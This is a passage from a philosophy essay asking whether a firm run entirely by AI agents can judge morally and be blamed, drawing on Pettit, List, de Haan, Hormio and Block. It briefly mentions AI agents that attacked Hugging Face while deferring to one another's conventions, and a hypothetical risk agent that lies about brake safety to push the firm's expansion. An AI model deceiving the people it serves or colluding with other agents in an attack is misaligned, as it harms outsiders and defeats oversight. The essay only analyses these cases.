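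Even agents with identical goals may not make up one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 twice. The pair therefore counts as one agent if each expects the other to adapt, but not if each only makes the best reply to what the other is doing. Copies may find this easier than strangers, because if both know that they reason alike, they can ignore the outcomes where their choices differ and choose 1.

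Copies also need shared beliefs to act as one. Suppose one copy at a depot finds that a van's brakes are worn, and another copy sends the van out because it didn't know about them. They are two agents with the same character. If all the copies used a common memory and followed one plan, it would be more natural to speak of one agent working in several places. A copy that exists for ten seconds to add up a column of figures is probably just part of the agent that started it.

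Whether copies of an AI system are one agent or many affects who can be blamed for what they do. If they are one agent, there is no group, and the question is whether a single AI system can be responsible. If they are many, probably either all of them are fit to be held responsible or none are, because fitness depends on general capacities that copies largely share. It would also be unfair to blame one copy for what another did.

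Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. If three copies read a file separately, they are more likely than three professors to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to encourage AIs to sort themselves into units that it can recognize. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold money and computing power, and would act through a digital certificate that its AI managers could share with subordinates. The managers would have good reason to share it only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's assets. A-corps that were careless about this would tend to go bankrupt, so the survivors would be fairly coherent agents. This may be too optimistic, since plenty of human companies with muddled goals survive for decades. Even if the surviving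 A-corps were coherent, they might not understand that anything is morally wrong. Arbel and colleagues expect them to obey the law in order to protect their assets, whether or not any of their managers care about the law, and that motive is enough for deterrence.

### The delivery firm and a trading network

The delivery firm seems to meet List's conditions easily. Its agents' findings on risk, cost and legality serve as its beliefs, and its goal is to save money within the law and a limit on risk. When a proposal passes, the firm acts on it. The rule turns the agents' findings into a single decision by the firm, and since each question goes to only one agent, there are no majority votes that could contradict each other.

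But the rule adopts only changes that save money, and bringing back the brake checks would cost money. The firm would therefore not bring them back even if the risk agent's estimate rose far above the limit or a new law required them, unless accidents became so expensive that the checks saved money. A single agent with the firm's supposed goal would bring them back at once. The firm therefore fails the causal test for that goal and lacks the flexibility that Pettit requires.

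The firm could easily fix this by also reviewing its past changes every month and reversing any that now break the law or the risk limit. These reviews might not have prevented the accident, because the estimate was still just under the limit. But the firm could then respond to new laws and worse brakes much as a single agent would.

The members of a group agent also have to keep adapting. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a whole is not an agent in any interesting sense if each of its parts has a policy that would stay the same however the rest of the world worked. If the three agents applied fixed formulas that did not depend on how brakes wear or what accidents cost, the firm would not be an agent in that sense. If they do adapt, the firm with a monthly review is a group agent, and it is literally true that the firm stopped the checks. This version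 of the firm is the one that might be to blame.

Now suppose there is no firm. Three hundred AI agents, each working for a different van owner, buy and sell deliveries from one another. One of them stops paying for brake checks so that it can offer lower prices, and within weeks most of the others do the same. The roads may be as dangerous as they were with the firm, but no procedure combined the agents' judgments, and nobody decided on behalf of them all. Each agent's own goals explain what it did. The network is not an agent, so it is not to blame.

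The causal test might give a different answer. In an idealized competitive market, goods go to whoever will pay most for them, as they would if a single planner were maximizing the total gains from trade. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as something people might intuitively treat as a collective agent. List can reply that successful prediction is only evidence of agency, and that nothing in the market represents the total gains from trade as a goal.

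A network like this could still turn into an agent. If its members agreed to keep prices high and punished anyone who undercut them, they would be a cartel with a common goal. If they then adopted a procedure for making decisions that bound them all, they would in effect have founded a company, even without registering it.

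## Must a group's moral judgment come from members who can judge morally?

The delivery firm stopped the brake checks, and its monthly review of past decisions makes it a group agent. But it is to blame for the injuries only if it was also able to judge that stopping the checks was wrong. Pettit thinks that almost any group agent can make such judgments. His short argument in *Responsibility Incorporated* relies on what the members can do.

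### Pettit's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group judges a proposition when its members put the proposition forward and settle it by the group's procedure, such as a vote.
2. So a group can judge any proposition that its members can put forward and settle.
3. Members can judge what is right or wrong in their own lives.
4. People who can do this in their own lives can also put such judgments forward as members of a group, and settle them there.
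5. So the group can judge what is right or wrong too.

Suppose a bookmaker offers to sponsor a rowing club with many teenage members. Anyone who can ask themselves whether it is wrong to advertise gambling to teenagers can also raise the question at the club's committee meeting. If the committee votes that it is wrong, that becomes the club's judgment.

The club's judgment need not match its members', as in Pettit's table. So a group's judgments can be its own even if its ability to make them comes entirely from its members.

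Some groups never discuss right and wrong, and some have rules against it. Pettit's distinction between remote and proximate ability applies to them. Someone who has left her glasses at home has a remote ability to read a menu, because she could go back for them, but not a proximate one. A dog has neither. A company whose constitution limits the board to questions of fact likewise has only a remote ability to judge morally, since the directors could amend the constitution one day and discuss right and wrong the next.

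It is less clear that a remote ability is enough for blame. List and Pettit did not worry much about companies that keep moral questions off the agenda, because they thought few would do so and the law should forbid it. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, replies that we still need to know what to think of a company that does it anyway, perhaps for profit. On his view, such a company is exempt from responsibility while its ban on moral questions lasts, since no member can get a moral point onto the agenda. Once the ban ends, people can hold the company responsible for what it did in the meantime, because they can trace its conduct back to its decision to impose the ban. Similarly, a drunk driver is to blame for a crash even if he was too drunk to avoid it. If a company's designers made it amoral from the start, de Haan blames the designers.

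The delivery firm's rule also limits its agents to questions of fact. If three human analysts ran the firm, lifting that restriction would be enough to let it make moral judgments. But if its AI agents cannot judge right and wrong at all, step 3 is false, and an open agenda would not help because nobody could put a moral question on it. The firm's conduct also cannot be traced back to an earlier decision to give up its moral ability, since it never had one.

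Someone might reply that the firm still has a remote ability to judge morally, because it could replace one of its agents with one that can, just as a ministry without any Arabic speakers can hire one. This reply has some plausibility, since groups survive changes of membership. But the ministry's staff know why it needs an Arabic speaker, whereas nobody in the firm could see a moral reason to want an agent that can judge morally. The firm would acquire one only by luck, for profit, or because the law required it. That seems a poor basis for blaming the firm for not having one already.

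The agents might still perform the outward acts of judging. Three directors who know no Finnish can vote on a motion written in Finnish, and the result may legally bind their company, but their vote does not give the company a view on the motion's subject. Putting a proposition forward, in the sense Pettit's argument requires, must involve some understanding of it.

A firm with such agents cannot gain the ability to judge morally in the way Pettit describes. To prove that the firm cannot judge morally, one would also have to show that there is no other way to gain the ability.

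### Why the ability might have to come from members

One reason to think so is that a group can think only through its members. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016) argue in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility* that groups do not have mental states in the way that people do. Members propose and jointly accept beliefs, goals and values for the group, then act on them much as actors act on their characters' attitudes. A group is responsible for a wrong when its action reveals values it acquired in this way.

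On this account, the delivery firm can have moral views only if its agents can accept them on its behalf. AI agents can presumably do that if accepting a view just means acting on it reliably, but if it means endorsing the view as correct, agents that cannot judge right and wrong cannot do it. Tuomela and Mäkelä had human groups in mind and describe members as "sentient and morally sensitive human beings", so their account doesn't settle which kind of acceptance an all-AI group would need.

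Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, rule out such groups more directly. They offer engineers and policymakers a framework for tracing who is responsible when, for example, a crewless ship hits a fishing boat. They treat an institution's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its human members. They also hold that AI systems are not moral agents, because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. It follows that an all-AI company is not a moral agent, though it could still have legal duties if the law recognized it as a company. However, they adopt the reduction as a simplification and do not argue for it, so it is a sign of how people may treat all-AI companies in practice but gives philosophers little reason to agree.

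Hormio (2024) gives a better argument in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*. Hormio imagines an online retailer, Atlantis, that pays its warehouse staff badly and neglects their safety. The workers protest in the car park, and Hormio thinks they are right to blame the company itself, because its conduct expresses the view that they matter little. Atlantis can hold and express such a view without being a moral agent. Hormio calls it a "moral actor" and thinks it can be fully responsible.

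But Hormio thinks a group could not even be a moral actor if none of its members were moral agents. Without members who can grasp new moral information and apply moral reasons to new situations, the group's moral position would stop developing, "as if it were frozen in time". For example, a company can write a careful policy on bullying, but people will eventually invent a new form of it online that no policy could have described in advance. Someone then has to recognize it as bullying.

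This argument is an improvement because it identifies a job that the members do, but something else might be able to do that job too. Hormio suggests in passing that AI systems might become moral actors as they grow more sophisticated. A single AI system has no members, so if Hormio is right, it is hard to see why only members could keep a moral position up to date.

De Haan also holds that a group's moral understanding depends on its members. In his view, a group's abilities change only if its members' abilities change. Organization still matters, because he counts being able to get a point onto the agenda as one of the members' abilities, and a group's rules can give or remove it. For example, a warehouse worker who notices a danger adds to the company's moral understanding only if her warning can reach the people who decide.

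Frank Hindriks, whose view de Haan discusses, argues that a company also needs moral policies that its members accept and follow, because otherwise the pursuit of profit will crowd out moral concerns. De Haan replies that Hindriks confuses having an ability with using it, since a law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle one.

Hedahl (2013), in *The collective fallacy*, goes further and denies that a group of moral agents must itself be a moral agent, even when it acts intentionally as a group. If so, having members who are moral agents is not enough to make a group a moral agent, and its organization must contribute something too. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, gives another reason to look beyond the members, since he denies that their states fully determine what a group thinks. It doesn't follow that the members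 could contribute nothing, but these views raise the question of how much the organization could contribute by itself.

### List's reply

List's point that different mechanisms could make an organization responsive to moral reasons concerns conversability, which means being open to challenge by reasons and able to answer with reasons. A referee worried that if companies are conversable only because the people in them are, an AI system may have no source for that ability. List answered that an AI system would need a different mechanism, though he accepted that building one would be difficult. The same answer applies to groups of AI agents, because having conversable members may not be the only way for a group to be conversable.

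This objection to the view that the ability has to be inherited is only half of what List needs, because it shows that the view is unproven, not that it is false. Similarly, the fact that all animals that fly under their own power flap their wings never showed that powered flight requires flapping, but it took an aeroplane to show that it doesn't.

List describes two ways to build moral judgment into a single AI system. Engineers can write moral rules into it or train it on many cases in which people have already judged what was right. A self-driving car, for example, could learn from thousands of traffic situations, each paired with a morally acceptable response. Written rules make it easier than training does to check in advance what the system will do, but moral norms are very hard to write down, and training may come closer to human judgment. Either method could in principle be applied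 to a whole organization, and written rules are the simpler case.

### A written rule for right and wrong

Suppose the founders of the delivery firm replace its old rule with a moral one. For each proposal, one agent works out whether harm is likely, another whether the people affected have consented, and the third whether there is an alternative. If harm is likely, the people affected have not consented and there is an alternative, the rule classifies the proposal as wrong and the firm rejects it. All other proposals count as permitted. The agents still cannot judge right and wrong, and none of them considers whether a proposal is wrong.

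| Proposal | Harm likely? | Consent? | Alternative? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop checking the brakes | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Always deliver last to the streets that complain least | No | No | Yes | Permitted |
| Break a stranger's gate to get insulin to a patient during a flood | Yes | No | Yes | Wrong |

The new rule would have prevented the accident. Like the tenure committee, the firm reaches a verdict that no member holds, but its case is more striking. The committee went against each professor's view on whether the lecturer should get tenure, whereas the three agents have no view on whether it is wrong to stop the checks.

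However, the agents' seemingly factual questions are partly moral. The chance that a particular van's brakes will fail tomorrow is tiny, but across the whole fleet over ten years an injury may be very likely. Whoever wrote the rule had to decide which of these chances to use in judging "harm likely". They also had to decide whether people consent to some danger just by using a public road. The agents can treat their questions as factual only because someone has already made these moral decisions.

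That is a reason to attribute the verdict to the rule-writer. When a taxpayer fills in a form and finds that she owes £400, neither she nor the form has judged that £400 is fair. If anyone has, it is the legislators who set the rates. Hormio makes a related point about a stone with a moral message written on it. The stone displays the writer's view, but arguing with the stone is useless. The firm's rule could be like a stone with many messages on it.

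On the other hand, the rule-writer may never have thought about brakes. She may be dead, or she may disagree with the verdict, which guides the firm's actions rather than hers. People also get much of their morality from others. A man whose mother taught him not to endanger people without asking them still makes his own judgment when he applies this lesson to his driving. List uses the case of parents and their adult children to argue that shaping an agent does not make someone responsible for everything it does.

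The man can ask whether his mother was right. He may come to see why consent matters and notice cases where her advice would be bad. Nobody in the firm can examine its rules in this way. The verdict on the brakes is the firm's in the sense that the firm's procedure produced it and the firm acts on it. But the rule-writer, not the firm, understands why those three facts should make something wrong.

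### A case the rule did not foresee

The other two proposals in the table show why this matters. Giving people the worst service because they complain least is unfair, but it doesn't harm them as the rule defines harm, so the firm goes ahead. Most people would happily break a gate to get insulin to someone who needs it, but the rule forbids this because waiting until the water goes down is an alternative. The rule doesn't take into account how waiting would harm the patient.

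De Haan requires a moral agent to be able to acquire moral knowledge reliably enough across a wide range of cases, which leaves room for the mistakes that people make too. He also allows it to do this by relying on what others tell it. So if the rule gets most cases right, one could say that the rule-writer has in effect told the firm that stopping the checks is wrong, and that the firm therefore knows it. But moral knowledge, as de Haan describes it, also includes knowing why things are wrong, and the firm does badly at this. If a resident objects that it is unfair to make her street wait every day, the firm can answer that no harm is likely, but it can't consider whether unfairness might matter as well. It can give reasons from a fixed stock but can't take up a new one, so it has only half of what conversability requires.

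The founders could let the firm revise its rule. In *Group Agents, Moral Competence, and Duty-bearers* (2023), de Haan argues that an agent is morally competent only if it has enough control over updating its goals, so a firm stuck with its original rule would not be morally competent. Suppose the firm reviews any part of the rule that attracts more than a hundred complaints, and tightens it if the complaints continue. It might then learn not to block people's driveways. But it would never learn that it is treating the quiet streets unfairly, because the people who live there don't complain. The number of complaints is only a rough guide to what is wrong, and someone would have to notice where it is wrong.

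One could add a rule for revising the revisions, and so on, but each rule would miss some cases. Humans don't have endless rules either. At some point a person just sees that a new case is like an old one in the way that matters. The firm lacks that ability, and more rules of the same kind would not provide it.

The founders could instead train a model on thousands of cases that people have judged and let it give the firm's verdicts. This is List's other method, and it might well handle the quiet streets and the gate correctly. But if the model can really recognize new wrongs, it seems to be a member that judges morally, and the firm has still inherited its ability from a member. To show that the ability can come from organization alone, we need a firm whose parts can recognize new wrongs together but not alone. Neurons in a human brain seem to do something like this, and the next section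 is about whether the members of a group could too.

It might still be fair to blame the firm for the kinds of wrong that its rule covers. We blame a six-year-old for hitting his sister even though he does not understand much about fairness or privacy. But he has some idea of why hitting is wrong, because he knows that it hurts, whereas the firm has only a rule that classes some proposals as wrong. If the firm made an exception for a profitable proposal that its rule classed as wrong, it would be breaking its own standard, but it probably would not understand what was wrong with doing so.

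### Can current AI agents judge morally?

So far, the firm's agents could answer only questions of fact. The language models behind today's AI agents can also answer moral questions. If someone asks a current model whether a delivery firm may stop checking brakes to save money, it will usually answer that this would be wrong and mention the people on the road who never agreed to the risk. It can reply sensibly to objections and can usually explain what is unfair about making the quiet streets wait. So it isn't obvious that step 3 of Pettit's argument is false of such agents.

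By de Haan's standard, good answers to a wide variety of moral questions are evidence of moral understanding. He allows that different kinds of agents may get moral knowledge in different ways, so it doesn't matter much if a model gets it differently from a person. But anyone who asks "Is this wrong?" has already noticed that there is a moral question. Nobody in the delivery firm asks the risk agent that; it receives two hundred pages of maintenance records and a request for a probability. A better test would put a moral problem on page 140, leave it out of the request, and see whether the agent brings it up.

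If the agent said nothing, that would not settle the matter either. De Haan's point about the law firm applies here too, because an agent that can raise a moral objection may still never do so while working out costs. It would be more worrying if the agent still couldn't see the problem after someone pointed to the page.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 show how norms can affect AI agents when nobody is asking them about ethics. When one agent told another to "please honor commit," the second gave in, and it seems to have treated the group's conventions as reasons to act. But pirates also keep their agreements with one another, and an agent can know what its group expects without seeing what the group owes to outsiders, such as the company it is attacking. The episode is therefore better evidence that AI agents respond to norms than that they judge morally.

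Philosophers also disagree about whether reliable answers would be enough. If Semler is right, step 3 could be true of AI agents even if they have no inner experience. But Keshet holds that sampling words is not committing oneself to them. This raises a doubt, because judging something to be wrong may involve a commitment.

A defender of the firm could answer Keshet's doubt by saying that the firm supplies the commitment. Once the firm has adopted a verdict through its procedure, others can hold it to that verdict. Someone who shares the doubt could reply that this is no better than voting on the motion in Finnish, because the firm would be adopting words that nobody in it meant.

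### Members who can judge but are still exempt

Even if AI agents can judge morally, they may still be exempt from responsibility for another reason. Porter and colleagues list reasons philosophers have given for denying that AI systems are moral agents, including that they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. They add a reason themselves, that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Of these reasons, only the lack of understanding directly contradicts step 3. An agent could understand that something is wrong and still be exempt because it has no choice about what it does.

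A man might have an illness that makes him say whatever he thinks and leaves him no control over anything he does. He is exempt from blame, but his opinions on right and wrong may be excellent. A hospital could ask three such people about each proposed trial and cancel any that two of them call wrong. The hospital's moral judgment would then come from people who are not fit to be held responsible for anything.

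Pettit's argument therefore requires members who can judge morally, but they need not be fit for blame. If AI agents are exempt only because they have no choice about what they do, their firm can still get its moral judgment from them, as groups ordinarily do. But it cannot get control from them, so it would have to control its actions in a way that they do not control theirs.

The case is different if the agents are exempt because they feel nothing. Hormio follows a tradition on which grasping moral reasons requires feeling, and on that view agents without feelings would have no such grasp to pass on. De Haan thinks that emotions matter only because they help humans recognize moral reasons, so other agents could recognize them in some other way.

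If the three agents in the original delivery firm could judge morally but were exempt for lack of choice, the firm was like the woman without her glasses, not like the dog. Its agents could have seen that it was wrong to stop the checks, but its procedure gave them no way to say so. The founders could have fixed this by adding one question about whether anything was wrong with the proposal, and a rule that objections from two agents would stop it. On de Haan's view, the founders are to blame for leaving that question out, but the firm would be to blame if they had included it and the firm had later dropped it to save time.

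## Can a responsible agent be built from parts that are not responsible?

Most adults are fit to be held responsible, even though they are made of cells that are not. A neuron, for example, cannot judge anything to be right or wrong. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, compares companies to people to explain the view, which he rejects, that a company's responsibility does not reduce to its members' responsibility, just as a person's does not reduce to that of "responsible" neurons.

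Spelled out, the argument from neurons is:

1. No neuron is fit to be held responsible, and neither is any other cell or molecule in a human body.
2. Most adult humans are fit to be held responsible.
3. An adult human is made entirely of such cells and molecules.
4. So something can be fit to be held responsible even though it is made entirely of parts that are not.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone thinks that cells can be to blame. Someone who thinks that nobody is ever responsible will deny that adults are, but that objection isn't specific to groups. Someone who believes that people choose between right and wrong with an immaterial soul will deny that people are made only of cells and molecules. They can say that the delivery firm is exempt from responsibility because it has no soul, but they would then have to exempt Volkswagen for the same reason.

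If the premises are true, there is no general rule that a responsible whole must have responsible parts. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss the delivery firm just by pointing out that its three agents are exempt. But the argument doesn't show that any particular group is fit to be held responsible. A newborn baby has roughly as many neurons as an adult, yet is exempt for years. As the child grows up, the connections between the neurons change most. This suggests that the arrangement matters a great deal, and that the right kind of parts can be arranged in ways that don't produce a moral agent. The firm's original rule about risk, cost and legality is clearly one such arrangement.

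The comparison suits all-AI groups better than the human groups it was meant for. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing everyone on board. Someone had altered the autopilot's route and nobody had told the pilot. As Baddorf recounts, investigators found that it was nobody's job to tell him. Baddorf accepts this as a rare case in which a group might be guilty even though no individual seems to be. But the airline's employees could all tell right from wrong, so they were at most excused, whereas neurons and the delivery firm's agents are exempt.

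### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. The fallacy of division is the same mistake in reverse. According to van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division*, the properties that do carry over are those that depend neither on a standard that varies with the kind of thing nor on how the parts fit together. Whiteness depends on neither, so a white chair has white legs. Lightness depends on a standard, so a machine made of light parts may be a heavy machine. Being poisonous depends on how the parts fit together. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but they combine to make table salt. Similarly, a cabinet of resolute ministers can be irresolute, because the ministers may want different things.

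Fitness to be held responsible also depends on how the parts fit together, as the newborn shows. So it is a fallacy of composition to say that the delivery firm must be exempt because its agents are. It is also a fallacy of division to say that if the firm is to blame, one of its agents must be too.

People who believe in group responsibility can make the same mistakes. They might assume that a board is a moral agent because all its directors are. Or they might conclude that at least one agent in an all-AI firm must understand fairness because the firm handles complaints fairly.

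Pettit's argument avoids the fallacy because it describes a procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's. Govier, in *Duets, Cartoons, and Tragedies*, thinks that every argument from individuals to groups needs a link of this kind. A terrific tenor and a brilliant soprano may sing a poor duet, because a good duet also requires them to sing well together. Govier is stricter than van Eemeren and Grootendorst, and thinks that someone who concludes that a biscuit is brown because all its visible parts are brown is right only by luck. This disagreement doesn't affect the case of responsibility, which fails van Eemeren and Grootendorst's tests anyway.

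An argument can be fallacious and still have a true conclusion. In *Holes and Parts*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, makes fun of the fallacy of assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. A character argues that no box can hold a mouse, because a box is only six boards, a mouse can walk away from any single board, and six times nothing is nothing. The argument fails because each board blocks the mouse in one direction, and together they block it in all of them.

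The joke works because everyone understands how a box holds a mouse. Nobody can yet explain in the same way how neurons produce moral judgment, and we know that they do only because we know people who can judge. A defender of the delivery firm therefore needs either an explanation of how its parts would produce moral judgment together or good evidence that they already do, and the comparison with neurons provides neither.

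### Minds as republics and societies

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume compared the mind to a republic. He held that a mind is a system of perceptions that cause, alter and destroy one another. A republic can change its members, and even its laws and constitution, and still be the same republic. Similarly, he thought, a person's character and ideas can change without the person becoming someone else.

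For Hume, people are to blame for harm if their conduct reflects their character, and no deeper self is needed. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral agents* (1998), Vinit Haksar thinks Hume overlooked that a group can have a lasting character too, and so can be accountable in much the same way as a person. Followers of Kant would reply that moral agency requires an enduring self and that groups are at best quasi-moral agents.

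Even if Hume is right about the self, this removes only one obstacle to group responsibility. A cat that torments mice acts in character, but it is exempt from blame because it can't judge what it does. The delivery firm may well have a stingy and careless character, and people may have good reason not to hire it, but it doesn't follow that the firm can tell that carelessness is wrong.

In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky proposes that a mind is a society of many small processes, "each mindless by itself". He calls these processes agents, but most are far simpler than agents in List's sense, and one might only stack toy blocks. If Minsky is right, intelligence comes from how the processes are joined together. This is a theory of the mind rather than a finding about companies, but it makes it easier to see how a whole could understand something that no part of it understands.

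List reverses the comparison, suggesting that a group agent is itself a kind of AI system, since he thinks agency can run on social hardware. He borrows the idea of "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who applied it to procedures such as voting systems. Minsky similarly observes in *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do* that we can often discuss how a community is organized without caring much about what its members are physically made of.

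If List is right, an all-AI company's electronic members and social structure are not reasons to exempt it from moral responsibility. But the right hardware doesn't guarantee moral judgment, since computers also run spreadsheets, which have none.

Comparing groups to machines can also count against groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* notes that Hakli and Mäkelä argue that neither robots nor groups are moral agents. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, argues that complex machines already meet List and Pettit's three conditions but are not blameworthy, so meeting those conditions can't be enough for blameworthiness. Someone could object that today's machines don't really understand the moral judgments they produce. Collins replies, using a thought experiment of Ned Block's, that the same doubt applies to groups.

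### Block's nation

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argues against functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, such as what causes it and what it causes. On a simple version of this view, a huge table could describe everything your mind does, with one line for each combination of state and input. For example, a line might specify that if the system is in state G and receives input 17, it produces output 191 and switches to state M.

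Block imagines giving each line to one of the billion people then living in China. Everyone has a radio, satellites display the letter for the current state, and the signals control an artificial body. For an hour, the nation makes this body behave as you would. (In Collins's version, each citizen plays the part of a neuron instead of a line in the table.)

Block doubts that such a system would have a mind, and especially that it would feel anything. But if someone asks the artificial body whether it is fair to make the quiet streets wait every day for their deliveries, it will answer, and reply to objections, as you would. The citizens may be excellent judges of fairness, but this makes no difference, because each of them only watches for one letter and one signal, which well-trained pigeons could also do. So if Block's nation can make moral judgments at all, that ability doesn't come from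 its members' own ability to make them.

This example supports the view that moral judgment can come from organization only if the nation understands what it says. Its designers copied the table from you, so it would sound thoughtful whether or not it understood anything. Block makes this point about pain, arguing that the best explanation of the system's winces is that its designers made it imitate us. The same caution applies to AI agents that learned to discuss fairness from human writing. Their answers may be evidence of understanding, but weaker evidence than the same answers from someone who had worked them out alone.

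### Where a firm is unlike a brain

The most obvious difference between the delivery firm and a brain is that the firm's parts are agents. Hilary Putnam proposed a rule that would make this sort of difference decisive for pain. Under his rule, which he meant to exclude swarms of bees, a thing cannot feel pain if it can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization that feeling pain requires.

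Block replied with another thought experiment. People much smaller than electrons live in a distant part of the universe. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them exactly as those particles would move. You settle there, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years your body consists mostly of them. Your brain works as it did before. Block thinks you could still think and feel pain. It is also hard to believe that you would no longer be to blame if you stole from the other settlers. So a whole can be responsible even if it has agents among its parts.

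Block concludes that what matters is how the parts' minds contribute to the working of the whole. The crews' opinions never affect your decisions, because the crews always fly as particles would. But the delivery firm bases its decisions on its agents' findings. That they are agents might therefore bear on responsibility, because it raises the question of whether the firm or its agents control what happens, which the next section discusses.

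A second difference is that a neuron typically has thousands of connections and the brain is active even during sleep, whereas the firm's agents exchange a few messages about each proposal. In itself, this seems to affect only how much the firm resembles a brain, since a board that meets once a month can still make decisions. Block answered the objection that his nation would think too slowly by saying that we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could see them converse only in time-lapse films.

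Poor communication does matter when it separates facts that must be combined to make a moral judgment. Suppose the risk agent knows that the oldest vans have the worst brakes, and the cost agent knows that the firm sends its oldest vans to the poorest districts. If each agent reports only a number, nothing in the firm can respond to the fact that poor people bear most of the danger. One extra message could fix this if it passed on either fact, but extra messages about fuel prices would not help. Some philosophers also think that a system's consciousness depends on how well it integrates information, but whether blame requires consciousness is a question for later.

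The firm's agents may also have goals that conflict with the firm's. A single neuron has no goals, but on Minsky's theory larger parts of a mind do, and their goals can conflict. *Conflict* describes a child at play whose mind contains a Builder, whose goal is to make a tower taller, and a Wrecker, whose goal is to knock it down. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play-with-Blocks, the process in charge of both, and eventually Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise in *Glossary of Terms*. People often have conflicting goals like these, and are usually still responsible for what they do.

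AI agents could also deceive one another. Suppose the risk agent wants the firm to expand, so it deliberately overstates how safe it would be to stop the brake checks. If an outside inspector had lied to the firm, the firm might have an excuse. But a driver who persuades himself that his brakes are fine, because he doesn't want to pay for repairs, has no excuse. The risk agent is part of the firm, as wishful thinking is part of the driver, but it has its own aims, as the inspector does. The lie seems a poor excuse if the firm could easily have caught it, for example by comparing past estimates with accident records.

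Conflicting goals therefore mostly affect whether a group has an excuse for a particular act. They would exempt the group from responsibility altogether only if its members misled or disobeyed it so often that it could hardly ever act on its own decisions. Similarly, we don't blame a person for what their arms do during an epileptic seizure.

### Replacing and copying the members

The founders could replace the firm's three agents overnight with agents from another developer, which nobody can do with a person's neurons. But companies survive changes of staff and Hume's republic survives changes of members, so this difference doesn't exempt a group from responsibility. If the rule, the records and the contracts stay the same, it is natural to say that the same firm is still in business and still answerable for the accident.

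Copying is more troublesome. Suppose that after the accident the founders set up a copy of the whole firm in another city. The copy has the same rule and records, and it is just as careless. On Hume's view, as Haksar describes it, the one we blame must have the same relevant character traits as the one who did the deed. The copy has those traits, but it never stopped the checks on the van that crashed, so it would be unfair to blame it for the injuries.

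Having the same character as a wrongdoer is not enough to make someone guilty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the harm the opposite view can do. During the partition of India, Hindus and Muslims attacked people who had done nothing, on the grounds that they shared characteristics with those who had committed atrocities elsewhere. Copying therefore bears on who is to blame for a particular act, but not on whether the firm is the sort of thing that can be to blame. The same problem would arise for people if they could be copied.

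An AI agent can also move to another group or work for two at once. A human accountant can too, and nobody thinks this exempts the accountant's clients from responsibility. It would matter more if a firm's ability to make moral judgments depended on a single agent, because the firm might lose that ability when the agent left.

### Are agents better parts than neurons?

Some responsible wholes clearly have parts that are not agents, and others perhaps have parts that are responsible agents. The delivery firm belongs in the middle row of this table.

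| Parts | A whole that is fit to be held responsible | A whole that is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Not agents | An adult human | A newborn baby |
| Agents, but all exempt | No clear example | A wolf pack |
| Agents fit to be held responsible | A company, if any group is fit | A crowd of strangers |

The gap in the table is a weak reason for doubt. Wolves can't discuss a proposal, keep records or change how the pack makes decisions. Groups of AI agents can do all of these things, and they are too new for anyone to draw conclusions from the lack of an example.

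In some ways, agents that can't judge morally are more promising parts than neurons. They can gather evidence, report it in words and notice when a plan isn't working, which leaves less for the organization to do. Unlike neurons, they can also take into account the group they belong to. The agents on the message board had a picture of their collective and acted on it, and Grinbaum thinks this was what made their social order special. Members who can do this could help a group keep its commitments, though those commitments may be bad.

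In other ways, such agents are worse parts than neurons. The more an agent pursues its own goals, the more likely it is that those goals, rather than the group's, explain what happens, as they did in the network of three hundred traders. Unlike a neuron, an agent can also hide what it knows about the brakes. It may have to be persuaded to cooperate, and a group of such agents may need constant supervision to remain a group agent.

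On balance, using agents as parts seems to make it easier to build a group that can judge morally, but harder to build one that reliably acts on its judgments. A lot depends on how the group uses them. In Block's nation, each citizen only follows one line of instructions, so the nation gets no benefit from their intelligence.

The delivery firm might use its three agents better by combining their findings. One agent can only work out who gains and who loses from a proposal. Another can only predict which proposals people would protest against if they knew about them, and the third can only find past proposals that followed a similar pattern. Whenever the firm has to reverse a decision, it adjusts how it combines the findings. In time it might reject the plan for the quiet streets before anyone complained, although none of its agents has any concept of unfairness. If the firm could also explain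 its decision and respond sensibly to new objections, it would be a good example of moral judgment that comes from how a group is organized.

A sceptic will suspect that the firm's moral judgment comes from the agent that predicts protests, since that agent may have to understand a good deal about fairness to predict reliably what people would find unfair. The founders could split its task among ten simpler agents, and split their tasks again, but the simpler the agents become, the more they are like neurons and the more the firm's ability has to come from how they are organized. More capable agents therefore make it easier to build a firm that can judge morally, but harder to show that the ability doesn't come from one of them.

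This is a problem for the theory that organization alone can produce moral judgment. It doesn't necessarily rule out blaming the firm, which could still get its moral judgment from an agent that is exempt from responsibility only because it lacks choice.

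## Does the group control what it does, or do its members?

Even if a company can tell right from wrong, it is to blame for what it does only if it controls what it does. But a company acts only through its members. When it signs a contract, for example, a manager does the signing, so the manager can seem to have all the control and the company none.

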